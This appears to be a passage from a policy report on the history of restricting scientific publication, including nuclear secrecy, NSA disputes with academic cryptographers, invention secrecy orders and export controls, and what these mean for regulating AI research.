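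The strongest evidence that withholding papers changed the war concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. Physicists use millibarns to measure a material's tendency to absorb neutrons, and a moderator needs a low figure.

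In April 1940, Fermi and Anderson measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns, which made a graphite reactor look feasible. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, the senior physicist over the Columbia group, eventually asked him to keep it secret. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured carbon's absorption at 7.5 millibarns, with a margin of error of one. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could work only if the figure was below about 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the Germans pursued heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart writes that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

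*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) translates the German reports and reanalyzes the measurements with modern simulations. Both sides had used an incorrect value for how carbon scatters neutrons, which inflated their absorption figures. The table shows the wartime and corrected values.

| Graphite | Wartime absorption (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Corrected impurities, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
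|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, United States | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, United States | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Bothe's graphite was worse than the American material, mainly because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. According to Park and colleagues, his most important avoidable mistake was copying the incorrect scattering value. He also attributed the boron's absorption to the carbon, which they consider excusable because a colleague's earlier test of similar graphite had found no boron. A published figure from Fermi might have made him suspect his sample. But Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist on the German project, had already predicted the right value, 3 millibarns, in 1939. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months of Bothe's experiment. When the German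 army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but still rejected graphite because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to produce.

The Americans solved that problem with an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, hotter furnaces and the highest wartime production priority. They had the improved graphite by late 1942, and Fermi's first reactor started on December 2. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940 and was short of coke of any kind for making steel. Park and colleagues conclude that a graphite reactor was not feasible for Germany in 1942. They add that Fermi's 1940 figure was almost certainly right by accident, since a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9 millibarns.

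Publication might still have helped Germany. Fermi's paper could have appeared in mid-1940, before Bothe's experiment, and given the Germans a reason to look for purer carbon sooner. They would then have had to find it and divert it from other war industries. *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a summary of research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, similarly concluded that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have made much difference because the project was far behind for unrelated reasons. The silence also kept the Columbia result from the British, who regarded carbon as an unlikely choice too and might have changed their minds.

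### How Moscow learned of the bomb

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing about fission. He correctly concluded that scientists in those countries were working on it in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort (Pais 1990, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*). A review committee reveals less if it lets harmless papers through, but by 1942 few American physicists were writing even harmless papers on fission.

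It is uncertain how much Flerov's letter mattered. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought it might have played some role, but spies had already provided much better information. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian David Holloway explains that a British report on how to build a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote. The Soviet government did nothing with it at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific leader, read the British report that autumn and decided that a bomb was much more feasible than his colleagues had thought.

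Soviet physicists also made progress on their own. In an unpublished 1941 paper, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium. They built on an open paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain. Peierls and his colleague Otto Frisch had used the same paper to conclude, in a secret memorandum to the British government, that kilograms would be enough. Keeping the memorandum secret could not stop other skilled physicists from using the published paper to reach the same conclusion.

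The most serious leak came from inside the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, passed details of the design to the Soviet Union. Documents that Russian intelligence released in 1992 show how detailed the stolen information was, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II*. Prepublication review could not have stopped Fuchs, who had authorized access to the information and did not need to publish it. Managed access is also vulnerable to insiders, because it depends on the reliability of everyone who is given access.

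The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Holloway thinks its physicists could have built one without espionage, though more slowly. Stolen results can also mislead. Pais remembered that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer hoped Fuchs had told the Russians everything he knew about the hydrogen bomb, because that would set them back several years.

### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear research under a civilian commission. Its strict secrecy provision was added to the bill in committee that April, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog post *Liminal 1946* (2013). The provision created a category called Restricted Data, which Physics World quotes the law as defining as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power.

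Unlike ordinary classified information, Restricted Data does not need an official to mark it. Anything that fits the definition is secret until the government declassifies it, which is why lawyers call it "born secret". The law is usually read to apply no matter who produced the information. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, give the example of a Princeton undergraduate who works out a weapon design alone. The student would hold Restricted Data without ever having had a clearance, a government grant or access to a secret document. Controlled unclassified information, by contrast, does not cover such private discoveries.

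A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, loosened the system so that companies could develop nuclear power. According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States might restrict AI, the act gave industry access to some of the data and let officials declassify information if its release posed no "undue risk" to national security. The act also added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data.

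Anyone who discloses such data intending to injure the United States, or having reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so, can go to prison. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance. Prosecutions are rare, partly because a trial could expose more secrets.

An author who does not consult the government has to guess whether the law covers a finding. In the early years, officials seldom declassified anything, and researchers often could not tell what they were allowed to publish or discuss, according to Cliffipedia's *Born secret*. Critics urged the Atomic Energy Commission to publish detailed lists of the kinds of data that were not restricted. A law that automatically makes findings secret avoids review delays like those at the CIA, but it can keep people from sharing work that a reviewer would have cleared.

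### The hydrogen bomb article

The main court test of this law came in 1979, in *United States v. Progressive*. Howard Morland had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He based it on interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees, combined with other public information.

The government sued to stop publication. It acknowledged that the underlying science was public, but argued that the article would reveal "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction, deciding that the danger met the standard from the Pentagon Papers case, under which the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He reasoned that a hydrogen bomb could kill so many people that the right to free speech could not protect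 instructions for making one.

About six months later, the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article. No higher court decided whether the injunction was lawful, so other judges do not have to follow Warren's decision. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether information can be born secret.

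The injunction delayed publication by a few months. The lawsuit was also evidence that Morland was right, since the government was unlikely to sue over a harmless mistake. A confidential review would have revealed less, but Morland had no duty to seek one, and a government request to cut passages would have shown him which ones mattered.

### Scarce material, and what secrecy cost laser fusion

Nuclear secrecy has a better reputation than these leaks suggest. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and there are no widely publicized reports of a terrorist group or other private organization possessing one. Physical obstacles are much of the reason. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a bomb on paper from public sources to show that the country needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. The government classified the design, but Phillips could not have built the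 bomb anyway because he had no plutonium.

Nuclear weapons required scarce material and enormous plants, which governments could control even after the information had leaked. The Soviet Union had talented physicists and stolen plans, but in August 1945 it did not know where it would get its uranium. Soviet officers had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first reactor. By 1951 the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

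The field's small size also helped. In 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the crucial neutron experiment, and nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate's office. An AI researcher today can post a paper online without asking an editor.

The rules hindered open research on laser fusion. In one approach, lasers heat a small metal container until it gives off X-rays, which compress a pellet of fuel until its atoms fuse. The goal may be a power station, but the physics resembles that of a hydrogen bomb, so much of the work was Restricted Data. KMS Fusion, a private company in Michigan, needed an agreement with the Atomic Energy Commission before it could pursue laser fusion with its own money. In 1976 the Soviet physicist Leonid Rudakov described related work in lectures at American laboratories, and US officials told the audience to treat what they had heard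 as classified. Researchers in Japan and Germany later published on the X-ray approach while their American colleagues could not discuss it freely. The Department of Energy declassified most of it in the early 1990s.

### Applying the nuclear rule to AI

Mark and Scher consider how Congress could follow the precedent of the Atomic Energy Act and authorize an agency to classify sensitive AI research methods, including those that companies and universities discover without government help. They call classification a sound policy for restricting dangerous AI but do not specifically endorse making it a priority. Others would limit such research by treaty.

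In their study, Mark and Scher acknowledge that no existing law gives an agency this power. A ban on publishing AI research would count as a prior restraint, so the government would need hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Writing in September 2025, they thought a court might find the danger from AI too speculative. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 would give the government a more concrete harm to describe, but only for findings of that kind.

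Ordinary rulemaking is also slow. Two White House reviews and a public comment period could delay a new rule by seven or eight months, so Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from some of these steps. An agency that had to repeat them each time the field changed could end up classifying methods that laboratories had already replaced.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on physical barriers, as Mark and Scher acknowledge. They compare chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science, but people can buy computing hardware far more easily than plutonium. The comparison holds best for the largest models, which need huge data centers. Even there, a training method that halves the computing power required lowers the hardware barrier. Limiting the spread of AI would then depend more on keeping such methods secret than limiting the spread of the bomb did, because uranium was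 scarce. Mark and Scher also quote the older version of the graphite story, in which withholding the measurement may have diverted the German program. Park and colleagues' findings make that a weaker precedent than it appears.

Zhang and Henderson argue that the existing Act may already apply to some AI systems. If someone could retrieve nuclear weapons information from a model whose weights anyone can download, the weights might be born secret. For a model that stays on a company's servers behind effective filters, the restriction might cover only the answers that reveal such information. Officials could subpoena the developer to examine what the model produces. This reading is narrower than Mark and Scher's proposal because it concerns nuclear knowledge inside AI models and would not restrict research on how to build them.

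They urge the government to tell developers what the thresholds are, since a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. But they also question whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets from public sources, governments may do better to focus on the later steps toward a weapon.

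## Academic cryptography and the National Security Agency, 1975 to 2000

In the late 1970s, the director of the NSA wanted a law that would control cryptographic information as the Atomic Energy Act controls nuclear information, but Congress never passed one. University cryptographers were free to publish their discoveries, and the agency had to rely on persuasion, research funding and laws written for other purposes.

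The dispute began with public-key cryptography. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had always needed to share a secret key first. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford showed how to avoid this. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key for decrypting it. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT produced a practical version, RSA, the next year. It derives both keys from two large prime numbers. With the small primes 3 and 11, for example, the public key could be their product, 33, and the number 3. To encrypt the message 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, the private key, and divides by 33 again to get a remainder of 4. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the 7, but nobody knew a practical way to factor the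 product of two sufficiently large primes.

According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), a study for the National Academy of Sciences, the NSA worried that open cryptography research might lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers the agency could not break, or to realize that their existing ones were weak. It also worried that published research might help them attack American codes.

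### The Meyer letter

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work, wrote to warn the institute that its articles on encryption might break the arms-export rules. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it was trying to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

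Hellman had already tried to avoid a conflict by asking NSA staff which areas of research to stay away from, but they would not tell him, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed both Hellman and Inman. After the letter, he consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded that publishing was legal. The arms-export law was the government's only plausible legal basis for action against him, and a prosecution might fail on First Amendment grounds. Schwartz added informally that Stanford would defend Hellman but could not go to jail for him.

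Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium in October. Schwartz advised against it because a long court case would be harder on a student than on a professor with tenure. The students wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. They stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work. The government took no action, and the letter that had deterred them from speaking had no official standing.

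### Davida, Nicolai and the Invention Secrecy Act

The government had more power over inventors who wanted patents. In October 1977, a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the Milwaukee campus. Six months later, the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. If he disobeyed, he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order included no reasons, end date, or information about whether he could appeal.

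Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases attracted protests and press coverage. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler order that October. In *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, her 1988 account for mathematicians, Landau reports that Davida's order came at the NSA's request and that officials later blamed it on a "bureaucratic snafu".

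Both orders came under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which made a wartime power permanent. Patent Office staff screen applications against a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to defense agencies. If an agency head decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must impose a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. An inventor may petition to have it changed or lifted. According to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the Patent Office forwards the petition to the defense agency that sought the order, which decides it. An inventor who loses can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

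Secrecy orders vary in strictness. One type controls disclosures that would amount to unlawful exports but otherwise allows the widest possible use of the invention. Another requires the inventor to treat the contents as classified. A general order covers cases that fit neither description.

Inventors have little way of knowing whether to expect an order, because the list of sensitive subjects is classified. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, notes that the most recent readable version dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators. The Act lets inventors claim compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) called this right "more illusory than real".

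At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures compiled in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. A speaker in *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders, put the number at 6,543 in fiscal 2025. Few of the orders affect people like Davida. Agencies imposed 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, none of them on private inventors, though they imposed 18 on private inventors the following year. The NSA asked for only two new orders between fiscal 2020 and 2024.

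The Act also applies only to people who seek a patent, which leaves a large gap. An inventor can avoid it by publishing and giving up ownership, or by publishing first and applying afterwards, which US law allows for a limited period. Nestor argues that a 2013 change in patent law widened this exception and made secrecy orders less effective. The Act also doesn't reach an AI company that keeps a training method as a trade secret.

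### Inman's case for control

Inman asked an internal panel what to do about academic cryptography, and it gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or find a voluntary arrangement. He first sought a law, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, that would have restricted research the government had neither funded nor supervised. A declassified NSA history describes the bill as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of limiting academic freedom. Hellman thought a law would also have failed in practice, because researchers would give a hundred talks about a result before submitting the paper.

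The NSA's best argument was that governments use cipher machines for decades. Some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing codes to last until 2030. A paper that revealed a weakness could shorten the life of machines that would take years to replace. The argument depends on adversaries not finding the weakness themselves. If they did, secrecy would leave American users relying on a machine they wrongly believed was safe.

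Hellman instead argued, in a memo to Schwartz, that poor commercial cryptography was itself a danger to the country because businesses were starting to keep their records on computers and send them over networks. Inman went to California to meet the researchers and found they were working on a problem his agency had barely noticed. He had thought the only buyers of encryption outside government were drug dealers. In 1981 a report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, also warned that weak civilian systems might increasingly threaten national security.

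The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. It had been reading cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main government funder of academic science. In the summer of 1980, Inman told the NSF that publishing the likely results of new proposals by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security. He suggested that they talk to the NSA about paying for the work instead. Adleman protested, fearing that his research would end up classified. The NSF funded both men but required Adleman to report any result that might need classification and withhold it for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to those terms and negotiated different wording for Rivest.

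This kind of early review depended on officials recognizing an important idea before anyone had worked it out. The NSA had already missed the most important one when it approved a grant proposal from Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to the agency's history, the proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

In 1980, the American Council on Education, a universities' association, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group at Inman's urging. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered compulsory review of every cryptography paper, with the NSA deciding what counted as cryptography. They rejected this partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None had sought a security clearance, so they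 never saw the evidence for the NSA's claims. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system.

Under a scheme proposed in 1981, the NSA would consult scientific societies, announce which subjects it wanted to review, and invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any cuts, changes or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the director of the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. This appeal was more independent than the one Pentagon employees have, and authors and journals could ignore both the NSA's requests and the committee's decision.

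Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful for attacking or building real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. He thought electronic spying on private companies endangered the country more than cryptography papers did. No compulsory scheme had arrived by 2000, but the rules the NSA was reportedly considering in December 2026 would come close to one.

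The NSA asked for very few changes in the early years. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982, and the NSA thought two of them had national security implications. He wrote that both cases ended in an agreement that satisfied everyone. Landau gives a total of 35 for the same period but also reports two requests for changes. By January 1988 the total had passed 500. The NSA would no longer give exact figures, saying only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had withheld work at its request.

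In 1989, an NSA spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the agency approved about 93 percent of submissions. At that rate, it would have objected in some way to about 35 of the first 500 papers. These figures cover only papers that authors chose to submit, and the most reluctant authors presumably submitted nothing. Neither Wallerstein nor Landau reports how long reviews took, so delays under this scheme are hard to compare with those under the Pentagon's.

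The NSA was not satisfied with the scheme either, worrying that a "blockbuster" paper might reach other scientists through a journal's referees before the agency's reviewers had finished. But cryptography was unusually well suited to voluntary review. Wallerstein pointed out that the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA had the expertise to read them. He thought other sciences would be much harder to review. The system lasted about a decade, and Inman recalled that it broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

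### The Fiat-Shamir order and Merkle's paper

In July 1986, the Israeli computer scientists Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir applied for an American patent on a way for a smart card to prove its identity without revealing its secret code. In a simplified version, the card holds a secret number *s*, and the remainder when *s*² is divided by a large number *n* is public. In each round, the card picks a random number *r* and sends the remainder of *r*². The card reader then requests either *r* or *r* × *s* and checks the answer by squaring it. Neither answer reveals *s*. A forger can prepare for only one of the two requests, so the chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million.

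The Patent Office had six months to impose a secrecy order and did so three days before the deadline, at the Army's request. The order required the inventors to warn every American they had told about the work that disclosing it could lead to prison, and to report the names of any foreigners they had told. By then, they had described the method at universities in three parts of the world and at two large conferences in California. Shamir asked the organizers of a third conference what to do about the paper he had sent them.

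American computer scientists called their contacts at the NSA, and a *New York Times* reporter called too. The Patent Office rescinded the order within two days. Shamir believed that the NSA had arranged the reversal, though the agency would not comment. According to Defense Department spokesmen, the Army would not have asked for secrecy if its evaluators had known that the inventors were foreign or that the work was already public. The evaluators could have learned both facts by asking. Landau attributes the NSA's apparent help to its desire for researchers to keep sending it their papers. Because that system was voluntary, the NSA had a reason, which the Army lacked, to prevent foolish censorship.

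By 1989, Merkle had moved to Xerox and written a paper on fast encryption that could run as ordinary software instead of on expensive equipment. Xerox showed the paper to the government while seeking an export license for a program. Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, reported that, according to Xerox executives, the NSA had told the company it would prefer the paper not be published. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper.

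Xerox did not publish Merkle's paper. One of its reviewers gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it over a computer network to more than 8,000 sites. Gilmore had broken no criminal law, and Xerox decided not to sue him. Merkle told the recipients that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

Gilmore said he had heard that Xerox was afraid of losing business with the intelligence agency. Xerox denied this and called the delay a business decision. In either case, Merkle, the paper's author, did not control whether it appeared. Under the voluntary scheme, authors were supposed to be able to refuse a request, but an employee may need permission to publish from a company that wants export licenses or government contracts.

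### The attack that IBM and the NSA kept secret

The best evidence for secrecy in cryptography comes from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 to protect unclassified data. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the National Bureau of Standards asked the public for designs in 1973 and 1974 and chose one from IBM after consulting the NSA. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds using lookup tables called S-boxes. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables, and some outsiders suspected the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

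The tables, known as S-boxes, made DES stronger. By 1974, IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. Differences that survive the scrambling more often than chance would predict give clues to the key. IBM chose S-boxes that weakened those clues. Coppersmith, one of the designers, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that an attacker would need more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen messages, or a million gigabytes. He explained that IBM had kept the reasons for its choice secret after talking to the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and reduced the American lead over other countries.

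Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s and published it in 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well, and that small changes to the design would have made it much weaker. Withholding the attack had therefore kept it out of the open literature for about fifteen years. DES protected American banks against it throughout that time, while foreign governments that did not know about the attack may have been using ciphers that the NSA could break. There is no public record of which ciphers the NSA broke this way, so the intelligence value of the secrecy is unknown.

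This success depended on unusual circumstances. IBM could build the defense into a product without explaining it, and few people could have found the attack. Schneier writes in *The Legacy of DES* that nobody outside the NSA had the expertise to analyze the cipher when IBM submitted it. Rediscovery became more likely as the number of academic cryptographers grew.

Designers who did not know about differential cryptanalysis also built ciphers without protection against it. Biham and Shamir used the attack against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and against a version of Khafre, one of the ciphers in the paper Gilmore had distributed. The NSA may have been pleased that a foreign cipher was weak, but it could not warn American companies about the same flaw without revealing the attack.

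Outsiders were also right to suspect that the NSA had weakened DES, though the weakness was in the length of the key. According to the agency's declassified history, it tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Removing one bit halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so removing eight made a brute-force search 256 times easier. In 1979, Inman called the claim that the NSA tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". In written answers published in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), the agency again denied imposing or trying to impose any weakness. These denials are a reason for caution about voluntary review, because an author asked to withhold a result usually has to take the reviewer's reasons on trust.

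### Britain's secret version of public-key cryptography

Secrecy gave GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, a much shorter lead over outside researchers. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, showed in 1970 that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a method in 1973 that was essentially RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found what outsiders later called Diffie-Hellman key exchange. GCHQ kept all three results secret until December 1997, when it released an internal history by Ellis, who had died a few weeks earlier.

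Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, and the MIT group developed RSA in 1977, so each of the practical methods stayed secret for less than four years. The NSA's history acknowledges that the Stanford researchers had no access to classified material, but says the agency "regarded the technique as classified". The NSA treated the idea much as the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear data, although no law allowed it to do so.

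Demand probably explains much of the difference between four years and fifteen. Companies connecting computers needed a way to exchange keys with strangers, and researchers in California and Massachusetts were looking for one. Far fewer people had a reason to develop new attacks on ciphers in the 1970s. GCHQ's secrecy denied Ellis, Cocks and Williamson public credit for more than twenty years, and by then other people had built an industry on the same ideas.

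### Bernstein and the export rules

By the 1990s, the main legal obstacle to publishing cryptography was export control. The government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and posting it online could count as an export. The NSA told Abernathy in 1992 that it approved more than 90 percent of the cryptographic products that the State Department referred to it for export licenses. The high approval rate did not satisfy academics who objected to having to ask for permission at all.

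In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish Snuffle, his encryption method, along with its source code. Officials said he did. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The government argued that it was regulating what the software could do, and that any effect on speech was incidental. Bernstein's lawyers argued that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. In 1996 a federal judge accepted that code was speech and ruled the licensing system unconstitutional.

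In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one against the export rules on encryption code in May 1999. The rules failed the conditions that courts had set for film licensing because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, put no firm limit on how long a decision could take, and did not allow a court to review a refusal. They also let people export encryption code printed in a book but not the same code in electronic form. Because a foreign reader could type in the printed code, this exception made it harder to argue that keeping the code from foreigners was essential.

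The decision lost its force as precedent that September, when the court withdrew it so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, while the rehearing was pending, the government changed the rules to let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. Researchers could now post publicly available source code without waiting for approval, provided they notified the government. The lawsuit was probably only one reason for these changes, since software companies had lobbied hard for them because foreign competitors were already selling strong encryption. Bernstein kept challenging the remaining rules until 2003, when a judge dismissed the case after the government said it would not enforce them against his research.

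Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that in hindsight he would have worried less about the NSA's eavesdropping and more about how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to American companies. He said less foreign traffic had been encrypted than he had feared, because the new methods spread slowly and nobody outside governments wanted encryption systems. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of the damage that weak commercial security could do.

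Defenders also learned from open research when to stop trusting a cipher. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours, confirming Diffie and Hellman's old complaint that the key was too short. The government was already choosing a replacement by open competition, and cryptographers spent a little over two years publicly trying to break the candidates. In October 2000, the government chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and in 2003 the NSA approved the use of the new standard to protect top-secret information.

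Public scrutiny can still miss serious flaws. Cryptographers had studied public-key encryption for almost fifty years before AI models found the weaknesses announced in December 2026. But the post-quantum methods that the NSA then told operators to adopt came from another open competition. It began in 2016, and researchers publicly broke several candidates before anyone had to rely on them.

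## Export controls and the exemption for fundamental research

The export rules that Bernstein challenged over encryption code also cover many other kinds of technical knowledge. An engineer can break them by emailing a drawing of a missile part to a foreign supplier, or by explaining a controlled manufacturing process to a foreign colleague in the next office. But under a broad exemption for science, researchers who are free to publish their results, and intend to, can usually share them with anyone before publication.

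### When knowledge counts as an export

The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover many ordinary goods as well as dual-use products, meaning civilian goods with military uses.

The ITAR's term for controlled knowledge is "technical data," the weapons know-how that Pentagon reviewers also check for. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations also includes anything covered by an invention secrecy order, so an inventor who showed such an invention to a foreigner could violate both the order and the arms rules. The definition excludes basic marketing descriptions and general scientific principles. A lecturer may therefore explain why some crystals detect infrared light, but may need permission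 to tell a foreign student how a manufacturer grows the crystal for a particular missile.

The EAR define "technology" as the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Whether sharing it requires a license depends on the product's place on a control list, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use. Most unlisted technology can go to most countries without a license.

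Under either set of rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a guide for its researchers, explains that a conversation can count as sharing, as can letting a foreign person inspect an item that reveals the technology. Giving someone a password to controlled files requires the same permission as giving them the files. Permanent US residents do not count as foreign for this purpose. For everyone else, Commerce looks at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department also considers earlier citizenships. If a Canadian used to be an Iranian citizen, for example, only the State Department would take the Iranian citizenship into account.

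Most information is no longer subject to export controls once it is published. The ITAR's public domain includes whatever the public can buy at a newsstand or bookstore. Under the EAR, researchers can also send unpublished work to the organizers of an open conference without a license if they intend it to become public. However, some published encryption software stays controlled unless its source code is also public, and Stony Brook warns that sending even public information to an embargoed country may require a license.

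Arms data is harder to release because the State Department's position has been that an author needs approval before making technical data public for the first time. In 2013 the department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group that had posted files for 3D-printing a pistol, to take them down while officials decided whether the group needed permission. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times.

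### One method and two colleagues

Suppose a university laboratory in the United States has found a better way to make infrared detectors but has not yet published it. The Commerce Department requires a license to export the method to China but not to Canada. The head of the laboratory wants to show it to two visiting researchers, one Chinese and one Canadian.

If the laboratory is free to publish the method and plans to, it can show the method to both of them. Such results are not subject to the EAR under BIS's current regulation, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. BIS says in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

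The exemption still applies if a company that pays for the work reads the draft to make sure it does not reveal the company's own secrets, or briefly delays the paper to protect a patent. But if the company can forbid publication of the results, the exemption no longer applies, and the Chinese researcher needs a license to see a method that the laboratory could have shown freely under a different contract. The same happens if the laboratory itself decides to keep the method as a trade secret.

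The exemption covers only what the research produces. If a manufacturer lends a laboratory a confidential process, that process remains controlled even if the laboratory will publish everything it discovers with it. The University of Mississippi warns that a project with no limits on publication may still need a license to ship a controlled instrument to a partner abroad.

Government funding affects the exemption only if it comes with specific conditions, such as a government power to withhold permission to publish or a ban on foreign team members. BIS does not count a general reminder that officials may classify the results. The exemption applies again once the researchers have met the conditions and are free to publish.

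If the detector were part of a weapon, the ITAR would apply instead, and the laboratory would usually need permission to show controlled data to the Canadian too. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* notes that the State Department generally refuses licenses for countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

| Circumstances | Canadian researcher | Chinese researcher |
|---|---|---|
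| Laboratory is free to publish and intends to | No license | No license |
| Sponsor checks the draft only for its own secrets | No license | No license |
| Sponsor can forbid publication | No license | License needed |
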